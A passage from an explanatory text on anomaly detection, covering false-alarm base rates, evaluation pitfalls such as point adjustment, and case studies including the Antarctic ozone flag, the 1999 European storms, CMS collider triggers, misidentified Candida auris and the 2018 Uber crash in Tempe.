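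Siffer and colleagues handle drift by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values before applying the extreme value method. This failed on magnetic field readings from a satellite, where the peaks mostly pointed upwards for the first 8,000 minutes and mostly downwards afterwards. The method had stored all the early peaks, so its upper threshold stayed too high. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. Their moving average also ignores values that the detector has flagged, so a permanent jump above the threshold would set off an alarm at every later reading.

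### When anomalies are rare

When novel inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are novel, and a detector catches 90% of novel inputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 inputs and raises 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Its AUROC is at least 0.89, and would be the same if half of the inputs were novel. The table shows what would happen if the detector still caught 90 novel inputs at lower false-alarm rates.

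| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 log records and two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusive record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are real. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection rate does. He assumed the number of intrusions, but his conclusion holds whenever attacks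 make up a tiny share of the records.

He also assumed that the installation had a single security officer, who probably had other duties. He thought that if most alarms were false, the officer would learn to ignore all of them, even with enough time to investigate each one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

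Limited review time therefore pushes thresholds up. Suppose the team in the first example can check only 200 of the 10,089 alarms a day. If it picks them at random, it will find about two novel inputs. If it instead raises the threshold until only 200 alarms remain, about 50 of them will be novel inputs, assuming the scores of normal and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width. But the detector will then miss about 50 novel inputs instead of 10. If the team can check only 50 alarms, the detector will miss about 69. Some developers keep the threshold and delay the response instead, as Uber did with the one-second pause before braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

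Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are in fact normal. A standard procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × α/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This adapts the threshold to how many anomalies there seem to be, but detecting rare anomalies requires a large calibration set. With 100 novel inputs in a million and α = 0.1, flagging 100 inputs requires p-values of at most 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 calibration points. With 9,999 points, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and at least 1,000 inputs would have to reach it. Even with a perfect score, only about 200 would, roughly half of them normal, so the procedure would usually flag nothing.

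### Point adjustment in time series

In a time series, an anomaly such as a pump failure may last for hundreds of readings. One alarm during that period may be enough for an operator to respond, which is why many researchers apply a rule called point adjustment before they score a detector. If the detector flags any reading in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts every reading in it as detected. False alarms still count individually.

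In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), a detector caught 20% of the anomalous readings, and 75% of its alarms were correct, which gave it an F1 score of 0.32. Point adjustment raised the score to 0.85.

Point adjustment can also give random guessing a high score. Suppose a recording of 10,000 readings contains one anomaly that lasts 500 readings, and a program flags each reading at random with 1% probability. On average, it will flag five anomalous readings and 95 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.017. The chance that it flags at least one reading in the anomaly is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If it does, point adjustment counts all 500 as detected, and the F1 rises to about 0.91. If the anomaly lasted ten readings, the chance of flagging at least one of them would be about 10%.

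*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compares random scores with seven published detectors on five popular datasets from water systems, servers and spacecraft. It also tests the overall size of the input values as a score, which needs no training. The table gives F1 scores, and the detector result in each column is the best of the seven.

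| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best detector, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Input size, unadjusted | Best detector, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.781 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.353 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.529 |

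After adjustment, random scores beat every published detector on four datasets but lose on SMD, where the average anomaly lasts only 90 readings. Without adjustment, random scores do badly, but most of the trained detectors also do no better than using the size of the input as the anomaly score. Even the unadjusted figures are optimistic, because Kim and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, and a deployed system has no labelled future data to use this way.

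A stricter rule, PA%K, credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch only if it flags more than K% of it. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) proposes counting each anomaly as one event, however long it lasts, and giving credit only for alarms within a set delay.

Recent benchmarks have largely moved to measures that need no threshold. *The Elephant in the Room* introduced TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 time series that uses VUS-PR as its main measure. VUS-PR builds on the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of anomalies caught as the threshold moves. In *Volume Under the Surface*, Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022) added a buffer around each anomaly, so that an alarm slightly too early or too late earns partial credit. The measure averages the area under the curve over many buffer widths. Point adjustment is still used, however. *LEAP*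 (2026), which presents a new detector, uses VUS-PR as its primary measure but also reports adjusted F1 so that readers can compare the detector with the benchmark's results.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests whether meaningless scores can still rate well under the newer measures. Lyu generated random and other uninformative scores for 250 time series and counted how often they reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. Lyu also varied how many attempts a dishonest or careless researcher could make before reporting the best one. VUS-ROC is the AUROC-based version of VUS-PR, and affiliation-F1 gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly.

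| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The two VUS measures differ because anomalies are rare. Each of these series has a single anomaly, typically covering 0.34% of the readings. With only one anomaly, the AUROC of a random score varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can look impressive. The precision of a random score stays close to 0.34%, so repeated attempts raise it little. On one of the five other benchmarks Lyu tried, however, many attempts could also inflate a precision-based measure.

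A wide buffer can also raise a VUS score by rewarding chance hits. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this with a formula from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score).

If random scores average 0.6 and the maximum is 1, a detector that scores 0.8 gets an adjusted score of 0.5, and one that scores 0.6 gets zero.

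## Correct measurements rejected as errors

Some false alarms occur when a system flags a correct reading of something that has never happened before. Two documented cases are the Antarctic ozone hole and the European storms of December 1999. Both involved automated data checks that did not use machine learning but followed the same score-and-threshold logic as the detectors described so far.

### The ozone hole and the 180-unit flag

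NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried an instrument called TOMS that mapped ozone from the ultraviolet light the atmosphere scatters back. Scientists measure the total ozone above a point in Dobson units (DU), each equal to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes how the software calculated ozone amounts from measurements of light. The calculation is unstable on its own, so the algorithm relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height. Total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably.

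Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, prints a letter in which McPeters says that the software flagged any value below 180 DU as possibly wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, an article on the climate science blog RealClimate, gives the same figure. This limit was 20 DU below the lowest standard profile. Satellites had measured values of about 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970, but McPeters knew of no reliable measurement below 180 DU before 1983. Some limit made sense because TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and other faults spoiled a small fraction of them.

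Slow computers and a lack of digital data links kept the processing nearly nine months behind. The team didn't process the October 1983 readings until June 1984, according to Bhartia and McPeters. (McPeters mentions July in a letter, and Schmidt gives August.) The number of flags for low ozone jumped. The satellite was well past its planned life of one year, so the team first suspected a fault, but soon ruled that out.

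They then looked for ground measurements, but the only Antarctic data available to them came from the South Pole station, which reported about 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's staff had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths, and scientists later retracted the data. But 300 DU was normal for the time of year, so the station's incorrect reading looked more believable than the satellite's correct one. A check that flags only unusual values could not have caught this error.

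The British ground station at Halley Bay had correctly recorded the decline in ozone, but its data did not go to the international archive that NASA used. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey wrote to NASA about values of around 200 DU and asked whether satellites confirmed them. The letter went to a group that worked with balloons at another NASA centre. There is no record that it reached the satellite team, which had not yet processed that month's data.

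In October 1984 the South Pole station sent data directly to the NASA team, confirming the satellite readings. The team submitted a conference abstract in December. Joe Farman, Shanklin and a colleague published the British findings in May 1985, and the NASA team showed its first map of the hole that August.

NASA's software deleted no data, and the team submitted its abstract five months before the British paper appeared. In the popular version of these events, the software deleted the low values, and NASA discovered them only when the British paper prompted a second look. McPeters traces the deletion claim to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data at the time and gave a wrong answer on the television programme *NOVA*.

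The abstract is important evidence because Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team's work, but it does not settle how quickly the team reacted. They write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Farman said, in an interview quoted in the comments under Gavin Schmidt's article, that about 70% of the October data carried flags and that nobody was looking at them. But he also said that NASA had not deleted the data and had known of the low values before his paper came out.

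The software had kept the flagged readings, so the team could process them again. The team made new profiles for very low ozone by extrapolating from the existing profiles for 250 and 200 DU. The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but a map of the hole made with them closely resembles one made later with correct profiles.

The flag was also badly suited to finding a gradual change because it tested each reading against a fixed limit of 180 DU. It could not detect the decline until October 1983, when the hole first became deep enough to cross that limit. The British researchers discovered the decline by comparing Octobers over many years. Shanklin's long-term plot of springtime minimum values convinced Farman that it was real.

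### The storms of December 1999

Three storms killed more than 130 people in Europe in December 1999 and caused losses of about 13 billion euros, according to *Three extreme storms over Europe in December 1999* (Ulbrich, Fink and colleagues, 2001). When the second storm, Lothar, passed Rouen in northern France, the air pressure fell by almost 26 hectopascals (hPa) in three hours. Automatic checks at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) rejected the observations from Rouen, along with other extreme readings.

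A weather forecast needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. ECMWF starts from a short-range forecast, known as the background, and adjusts it towards new observations. Before it does so, it compares each observation with the background and rejects the observation if

|o − b| > α × √(σ_o² + σ_b²),

where o is the observed value, b is the background value, σ_o and σ_b are the typical errors of each, and α is the threshold.

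Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, put the typical errors of automatic pressure stations and of the forecast at around 0.5 hPa each. The difference between a reading and the forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.71 hPa, so a threshold of six standard deviations rejects any reading that differs from the forecast by more than about 4 hPa.

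The rule measures how far the barometer and the forecast disagree, but not which one is wrong. Suppose the forecast gives 975 hPa at a station and the barometer reads 969. The difference of 6 hPa is 8.5 standard deviations, so the system rejects the reading. But near the centre of a violent storm, the forecast may easily be wrong by 5 hPa. If σ_b, the standard deviation assumed for the forecast error, were 5 hPa, the same difference would be only 1.2 standard deviations and the reading would pass. ECMWF later began to estimate the background error for each weather situation, which typically gives larger values near storm centres.

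The rule also judged each reading on its own. France and Germany had a dense network of good stations, and neighbouring stations reported similarly low pressures. A buddy check, which compares stations with each other, can use that agreement. Another research group showed in 2001 that an adaptive buddy check would have accepted the readings from these storms.

The third storm, Martin, arrived on 27 December. ERA-Interim, a later reconstruction of past weather that used the same kind of check, rejected most of the pressure readings near its centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. A manual analysis showed that every French observation was correct. Without the rejected readings, the reconstruction made the storm too weak and placed it too far east.

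### Giving outliers less weight

ECMWF changed how it handles outlying observations in September 2009. The old system's second check treated any outlier that had passed the first as probably a gross error with no useful information. An observation's weight therefore dropped from full to almost nothing over a narrow range of departures from the forecast.

Tavolato and Isaksen tested that assumption on 18 months of observations. If outliers were mostly gross errors unrelated to the weather, very large departures would be about as common as moderately large ones. Instead, the number of observations fell steadily as the departure grew, although more slowly than in a bell curve. In one exception, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above freezing with a minus sign for about three months in 2007, and these gross errors produced departures spread almost evenly over a wide range.

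The new method uses the Huber norm, a formula from the 1960s and 1970s that limits the influence of extreme values, as median-based scaling does. Let x be an observation's departure from the forecast divided by its typical error. The analysis is the state of the atmosphere with the smallest total penalty for disagreeing with the data, and the penalty for one observation is

x² if |x| ≤ c, and 2c|x| − c² if |x| > c.

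The penalty is the ordinary squared one for departures up to a constant c, which differs between kinds of instrument. Beyond c, the penalty grows linearly, so an outlier's influence on the analysis levels off. Tavolato and Isaksen define an observation's weight as this penalty divided by the squared one. With c = 1, a departure of 2 gets a weight of 75%, a departure of 4 gets 44%, and a departure of 10 still gets 19%.

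Because outliers could now do less damage, ECMWF raised the first check's limit from typically about 5 standard deviations to about 15. It kept a limit to catch obvious faults, such as a temperature of absolute zero. The table shows the effect on 5.4 million pressure readings from land stations in late 2008.

| Treatment of the reading | Old method | Huber method |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the first check | 0.58% | 0.19% |
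| Accepted with a weight below 25% | 0.11% | 0.42% |

The two rows add up to 0.69% for the old method and 0.61% for the new one, so the system still flags nearly as many readings as suspect. But most of them now keep some influence on the analysis, and several that agree can shift it together. The figures also show that a bell curve describes the extremes poorly. If the departures had followed a bell curve, a limit of five standard deviations would have rejected about three of these readings instead of the actual 31,000.

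The results for Lothar are modest. Tavolato and Isaksen compared the lowest pressure in several analyses with the lowest reading on the morning of 26 December.

| Source | Lowest pressure | Difference from the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Station reading | 962.4 hPa | – |
| ERA-Interim, old method | 978.0 hPa | 15.6 hPa |
| Huber method, same resolution | 976.9 hPa | 14.5 hPa |
| Huber method, finest resolution tested | 974.3 hPa | 11.9 hPa |

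The new method alone removed only 1.1 hPa of the error, and a finer grid removed another 2.6 hPa. The rejected readings therefore caused less of the error than the grid, which was too coarse for such a compact storm. The results for Martin improved more clearly. Every station received a weight of at least 16%, the storm's centre moved west to where the observations placed it, and its central pressure fell significantly.

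In another case, from June 2008, the old check rejected balloon and aircraft readings over North America that lay just outside its limits, and the five-day forecast for Europe was exceptionally poor. The forecast improved drastically when Tavolato and Isaksen repeated it with the Huber method, which used all these readings. Over three ordinary months, the average benefit was small in the Northern Hemisphere and absent in the Southern Hemisphere, as one would expect of a change that matters mainly in rare situations.

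Relaxing the limits also let in bad data. During testing, an isolated Antarctic station's hourly pressure readings were off by an almost constant 18 hPa, probably because the system had the wrong altitude for the station. The old limits would have rejected these readings, but some narrowly passed the new ones. Each had little weight, but together they pulled the analysis towards the wrong pressure. This brought the next forecast closer to the station's readings, so more of them passed. Within a few rounds, the background forecast had moved about 8 hPa in the wrong direction.

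ECMWF solved this by widening the range of a separate procedure that estimates and removes constant errors at each station. The researchers noticed the problem only because they could compare the results with an analysis made without the new method. The weighting formula alone could not distinguish the French case, in which many independent instruments agreed, from the Antarctic case, in which one instrument repeated the same error.

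ECMWF did not extend the relaxed checks to satellite data at that time. Clouds and rain contaminate some satellite measurements, so many of the outliers in that data really are errors.

### Collider triggers and the data they must discard

The ozone team could return to its flagged readings, and the barometer readings from 1999 still exist, but particle colliders cannot keep all their data. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside a detector called CMS. A system called the Level-1 trigger decides within 3.8 microseconds whether to keep the record of each crossing, called an event. It passes on about 100,000 events a second, or 0.25% (*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2025). A second stage cuts this to about 9,000 a second (Moallemi, *Particle-Based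 Representation Learning for Anomaly Detection in the CMS High-Level Trigger*, 2026). CMS thus keeps roughly one event in 4,400 and permanently loses the rest.

Most of the selection rules look for signatures that physicists have specified in advance, such as a particle above a certain energy, so an unexpected kind of particle could fail all of them. For this reason, CMS added two machine learning detectors to the Level-1 trigger, as *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) explains. These detectors keep events with high anomaly scores, whereas in the ozone and storm cases unusual measurements were rejected.

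Both detectors learned from a random sample of collisions, without examples of new physics:

- AXOL1TL scores a short list of the particles and energies that the trigger has already reconstructed. It is a variational autoencoder, a type whose training also pulls the compressed numbers for ordinary events towards zero. In 2024 its score was the sum of the squares of these numbers, so it could skip the decoder and save time.
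- CICADA scores the pattern of energy deposits before any reconstruction, as if it were an image. A full autoencoder is too large for the trigger's chips, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the networks compute a score in 50 to 80 billionths of a second. CMS sets the networks' thresholds according to how many events the system can keep. The table, based on CMS counts, shows what AXOL1TL selected at three thresholds in 2024. An event is unique if no other Level-1 rule would have kept it.

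| Threshold | Events selected | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17% |
| Tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12% |
| Very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |

The unique share falls as the threshold rises because AXOL1TL tends to select crowded, high-energy events, which the conventional rules usually keep anyway. Many of the unique events lie just below the energy limits of those rules. CICADA started later and selected only about 12 million events at its medium threshold, of which 2.2 million were unique. According to Vami, the unique events make up less than 1% of all the events the Level-1 trigger passes on, so collecting them adds little to the load.

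To check that AXOL1TL's scores reflect real physics, CMS looked at events with pairs of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. Two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, showed up clearly among the events AXOL1TL selected, and the rarer Z boson stood out more. This suggests that AXOL1TL favours at least some rare processes. CMS cannot tell from this check how many unknown processes would score too low to be kept, because it no longer has those events.

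This data has not yet led to a discovery. Physicists will need to analyse large samples statistically, since a single odd event proves little. An earlier CMS search used five anomaly detection methods on collisions from 2016 to 2018 and found no significant excess, but it could examine only events that had passed the conventional rules.

Changes in the beam or instruments shift the scores of ordinary events, so the CMS Collaboration monitors its anomaly detectors continuously and retrains them periodically. In 2025 it replaced AXOL1TL's score with the squared reconstruction error. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the new version catches more events from most kinds of simulated new physics at the same total rate of selected events.

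ATLAS, another LHC experiment, has also introduced an anomaly trigger, GELATO. Giacalone reports rates of one event a second at its first stage and one every ten seconds at its second, far below the targets of 500 and 10 a second. CERN switched the collider off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030.

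## New things recorded under known categories

A system can accept something new and record it under the nearest category it knows, and the resulting record looks like any other. By contrast, when the weather centre rejected correct barometer readings in 1999, it left a record of the rejection. An ordinary classifier is prone to misfiling new things because softmax divides all the probability among the known categories. The error also occurs in automated systems that are not neural networks, and in systems that have a label for unknown objects.

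### A yeast missing from the database

In 2009, researchers in Japan described a new species of yeast, *Candida auris* (since renamed *Candidozyma auris*), from a patient's ear. It resists several antifungal drugs, spreads between hospital patients and can cause fatal blood infections. For years, laboratory systems often misidentified it as another species, usually its relative *Candida haemulonii*.

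One widely used system is Vitek 2, made by the French company bioMérieux. It is automated, but it compares samples with a database of known profiles and is not a neural network. bioMérieux's *VITEK® 2 YST* (2021), the instructions for its yeast test, sets out the procedure:

1. A technician grows the yeast, mixes it with salt water and loads it into a plastic card.
2. The card runs 46 biochemical tests, such as whether the yeast can feed on a particular sugar. Results take about 18 hours.
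3. The software compares the reactions with the typical reactions of each species in its database.
4. If one species fits clearly, the software reports its name with a "percent probability" from 85 to 99. A perfect match to a unique pattern gets 99.
5. If two or three species fit, it lists them all, with probabilities that add up to 100. This result is called low discrimination.
6. If more than three species fit, or none does, it reports that the result is inconclusive or the organism unidentified.

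The last step can detect anomalies, but it has to allow for natural variation. Suppose strains of a known species differ from its standard profile on up to three of the 46 tests. A system that accepts all these strains must allow three mismatches, so it will also accept a new species that differs on only two. The percent probability does not reveal this error, because it measures how well the reactions fit a species in the database, not whether the database includes the true species.

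*C. auris* was a near relative of this kind. Kathuria, Singh and colleagues (2015) found in *Multidrug-Resistant Candida auris Misidentified as Candida haemulonii* that it can use three nutrients that *C. haemulonii* cannot. The Vitek 2 card tests for two of them, but a mismatch or two was apparently not enough to rule out the wrong species. *C. auris* also grows well at 42°C, unlike *C. haemulonii*, but the card doesn't test for that.

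### Wrong names in India, Israel and Colombia

Kathuria and colleagues re-tested 102 isolates (yeasts grown from patients' samples) from five Indian hospitals. Vitek 2 had identified 100 of them as *C. haemulonii* and two as *C. famata*, but DNA sequencing showed that 90 were *C. auris*. Vitek 2 had reported a match of at least 91% for 90 isolates, though not necessarily the same 90. Only 12 isolates were not *C. auris*, so at least 78 isolates of the new yeast had been misidentified with high confidence.

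In *Multidrug-Resistant Candida haemulonii and C. auris, Tel Aviv, Israel* (2017), Ben-Ami, Berman and colleagues report finding 40 isolates labelled *C. haemulonii* in records going back to 2009. Only nine were still available for testing. Six were *C. auris*, including all five from blood, and the other three were *C. haemulonii*, as labelled. The species of the remaining 31 is unknown.

Recording both species under one name hid a large difference in how dangerous they are. When the researchers infected mice with weakened immune systems, all those given *C. haemulonii* were alive after 12 days, but only 20% of those given *C. auris* survived the first five days. Two of the five patients with *C. auris* in their blood died in hospital.

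Colombia's national health institute searched its records for *C. auris* in 2016, after an alert from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Escandón, Cáceres and colleagues (2018), in *Notes from the Field*, report that the search found no cases from 2012 to 2016. But the same database held 75 isolates labelled *C. haemulonii*, a yeast that rarely causes invasive infections. The institute obtained 45 of them, and all were *C. auris*.

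By May 2017, the institute had confirmed 123 cases. Hospital laboratories had correctly identified only six. The table covers the 119 cases for which both the system and its result are known.

| System | Isolates | Reported as *C. haemulonii* | Reported as another wrong species | No species reported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitek 2 | 71 | 69 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BD Phoenix | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
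| MicroScan | 17 | 0 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| MALDI-TOF Biotyper | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Indian study began with suspect labels, so it shows how often those labels were wrong, but not how often *C. auris* was mislabeled. The Colombian figures come closer to measuring the latter, but they probably still miss cases because, after the institute's alert, hospitals sent in only the isolates they suspected.

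Each wrong record looked sound on its own, with a real species name and usually a high match. Together, the records looked odd because a rare yeast was turning up too often. Morales-López, Parra-Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive Infections with Multidrug-Resistant Yeast Candida auris, Colombia*, re-tested isolates from 17 patients partly for that reason, and all were *C. auris*. A system that checks each sample separately cannot detect this pattern.

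About 35% of those 17 patients died within 30 days, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the wrong names contributed. (Its abstract gives an average delay of 27.5 days before correct identification. According to the main text, that figure is the time from admission to the isolation of the yeast.)

### When the system gives no name

Some systems returned no species for *C. auris*, which at least showed that the yeast needed checking. According to *Candida auris in Healthcare Facilities, New York, USA, 2013–2017*, clinical laboratories sent the state laboratory 13 yeasts without an identification, and 11 were *C. auris*. Of the 38 yeasts labelled *C. haemulonii*, 35 were *C. auris*. A missing identification was nearly as strong a sign of *C. auris* as the usual wrong one, and it can prompt a check even when nobody knows which wrong name to expect. However, these laboratories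 already suspected *C. auris*, so the proportions would be lower among unidentified yeasts in general.

In Colombia, MicroScan gave no name for four of its 17 isolates, while Vitek 2 gave none for two of its 71. But MicroScan's wrong answers were harder to notice because they were spread over four species, including the common *Candida albicans*, and so did not produce a suspicious rise in one rare yeast.

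MALDI-TOF, a form of mass spectrometry, identifies a yeast by comparing its spectrum with stored ones. Kathuria and colleagues describe one such system, which gives more familiar samples higher match scores. A score of 2 or more supports a species name, a score from 1.7 to 1.99 supports only the genus (the wider group), and a lower score means no identification. On the first attempt, 77 of the 90 Indian *C. auris* isolates scored above 2 and the other 13 scored in the middle range. All 13 scored higher when the researchers repeated the test.

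This system already had three *C. auris* strains in its database. *External Quality Assessment Evaluating the Ability of Dutch Clinical Microbiological Laboratories* shows the importance of the database. In that study, 47 laboratories received three *C. auris* isolates. Of the 33 laboratories with Bruker's mass spectrometry system, 32 identified all three correctly, compared with only three of the 12 with bioMérieux's. Across all isolates, the laboratories gave a wrong species name 17 times and answered only "Candida species" or "yeast" 19 times, which was less precise but did not hide that the species was unidentified.

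When a species is missing from its database, an identification system can return either no identification or a wrong name. For example, the Vitek 2 database probably has no profile for the bacterium *Kerstersia gyiorum*. In *Comparison of three routine methods for the identification of Kerstersia gyiorum*, Vitek 2 failed to identify it in seven cases and gave a wrong name in eight. The outcome probably depends on how closely a strain resembles an entry in the database.

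### Adding the missing species

bioMérieux added *C. auris* to the Vitek 2 database in 2017. Ambaraghassi, Dufresne and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Candida auris by Use of the Updated Vitek 2*, had three Montreal laboratories test the new version on 35 isolates from the yeast's four main genetic branches. The table gives averages over the three laboratories. "Undecided" means that the system listed *C. auris* alongside other species.

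| Branch | Isolates | Correct | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South American | 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| South Asian | 13 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| African | 10 | 7% | 63% | 30% |
| East Asian | 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 35 | 52% | 27% | 21% |

The species was now in the database, but some of its members did not match the expected profile, which is a form of covariate shift. The African isolates, unlike nearly all the others, could feed on the sugar rhamnose. The East Asian isolates could not use N-acetylglucosamine, a nutrient that nearly all the others could. When the system gave a wrong answer, it nearly always named another relative, *C. duobushaemulonii*.

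The 52% average depends on the mix of branches tested. In a survey that Ambaraghassi and colleagues cite, 90% of 73 US isolates belonged to the South Asian branch, which the system identified correctly 74% of the time. When the system did report *C. auris*, the result appeared trustworthy, since it gave that name to none of the nine isolates of related species.

A later version did better in Istanbul, where it correctly identified 36 of 44 *C. auris* isolates, misidentified three and failed to identify five (Erkose-Genc, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026, *The Value of the VITEK 2 System in Routine Laboratory Identification*). But the researchers used mass spectrometry to check only results that were uncertain or conflicted with conventional methods, so a confident but wrong identification that agreed with those methods would have counted as correct.

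Laboratories can also re-test any result that names a species *C. auris* is known to be mistaken for. bioMérieux's instructions for newer software attach a warning to three related species, and CDC's *Identification of C. auris* lists the wrong names each system tends to give it. Such lists cover only confusions already discovered. Until May 2024, the hospital studied in *Mortality of Candidozyma auris Candidemia Compared with Non-C. auris Candidemia* re-tested only Vitek 2 results that named *C. haemulonii* or *C. duobushaemulonii*, so it may have missed *C. auris* reported under other names. A review from October 2026, *Candida auris in the Middle East and North Africa*, concludes that misidentification has repeatedly delayed recognition of outbreaks.

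### An "other" object on a road in Tempe

Reporting something as unknown helps only if the rest of the system responds sensibly. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data.

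The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The software predicted each object's path by combining a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane, with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history).

Two design rules made these predictions unreliable. The software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. It also gave objects labeled "other" no goal and assumed they were standing still, so it considered them obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. The table shows how it applied these rules as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

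| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still after each change, otherwise travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
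| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Speed cannot be calculated from a single position, so after nearly every change of label the woman appeared to be standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane instead of across it, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have led it to predict that she would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept the same label and observed their movement.

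At 1.5 seconds, the "other" label made matters worse because the software assumed that the object partly in its lane would stay there. It planned to steer around the object on the right, the direction the woman was walking. Within 0.3 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

The software now detected an emergency, but its design delayed any braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

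Deceleration was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At 20 metres per second, roughly the test car's speed, a car needs about 42 metres to stop under those limits. The test car covered that distance in its last 2.2 seconds, so it could have stopped if it had recognised the danger about one second earlier. At that point, the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

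The system did not treat the changing labels as a warning, although they were good evidence that the object fit no known category. The software tracked the woman until the crash and reported no sensor or system failure. The operator, who was supposed to be the safeguard, was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

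Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation therefore does not show whether keeping the history would have been enough with a wrong label. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without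 the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

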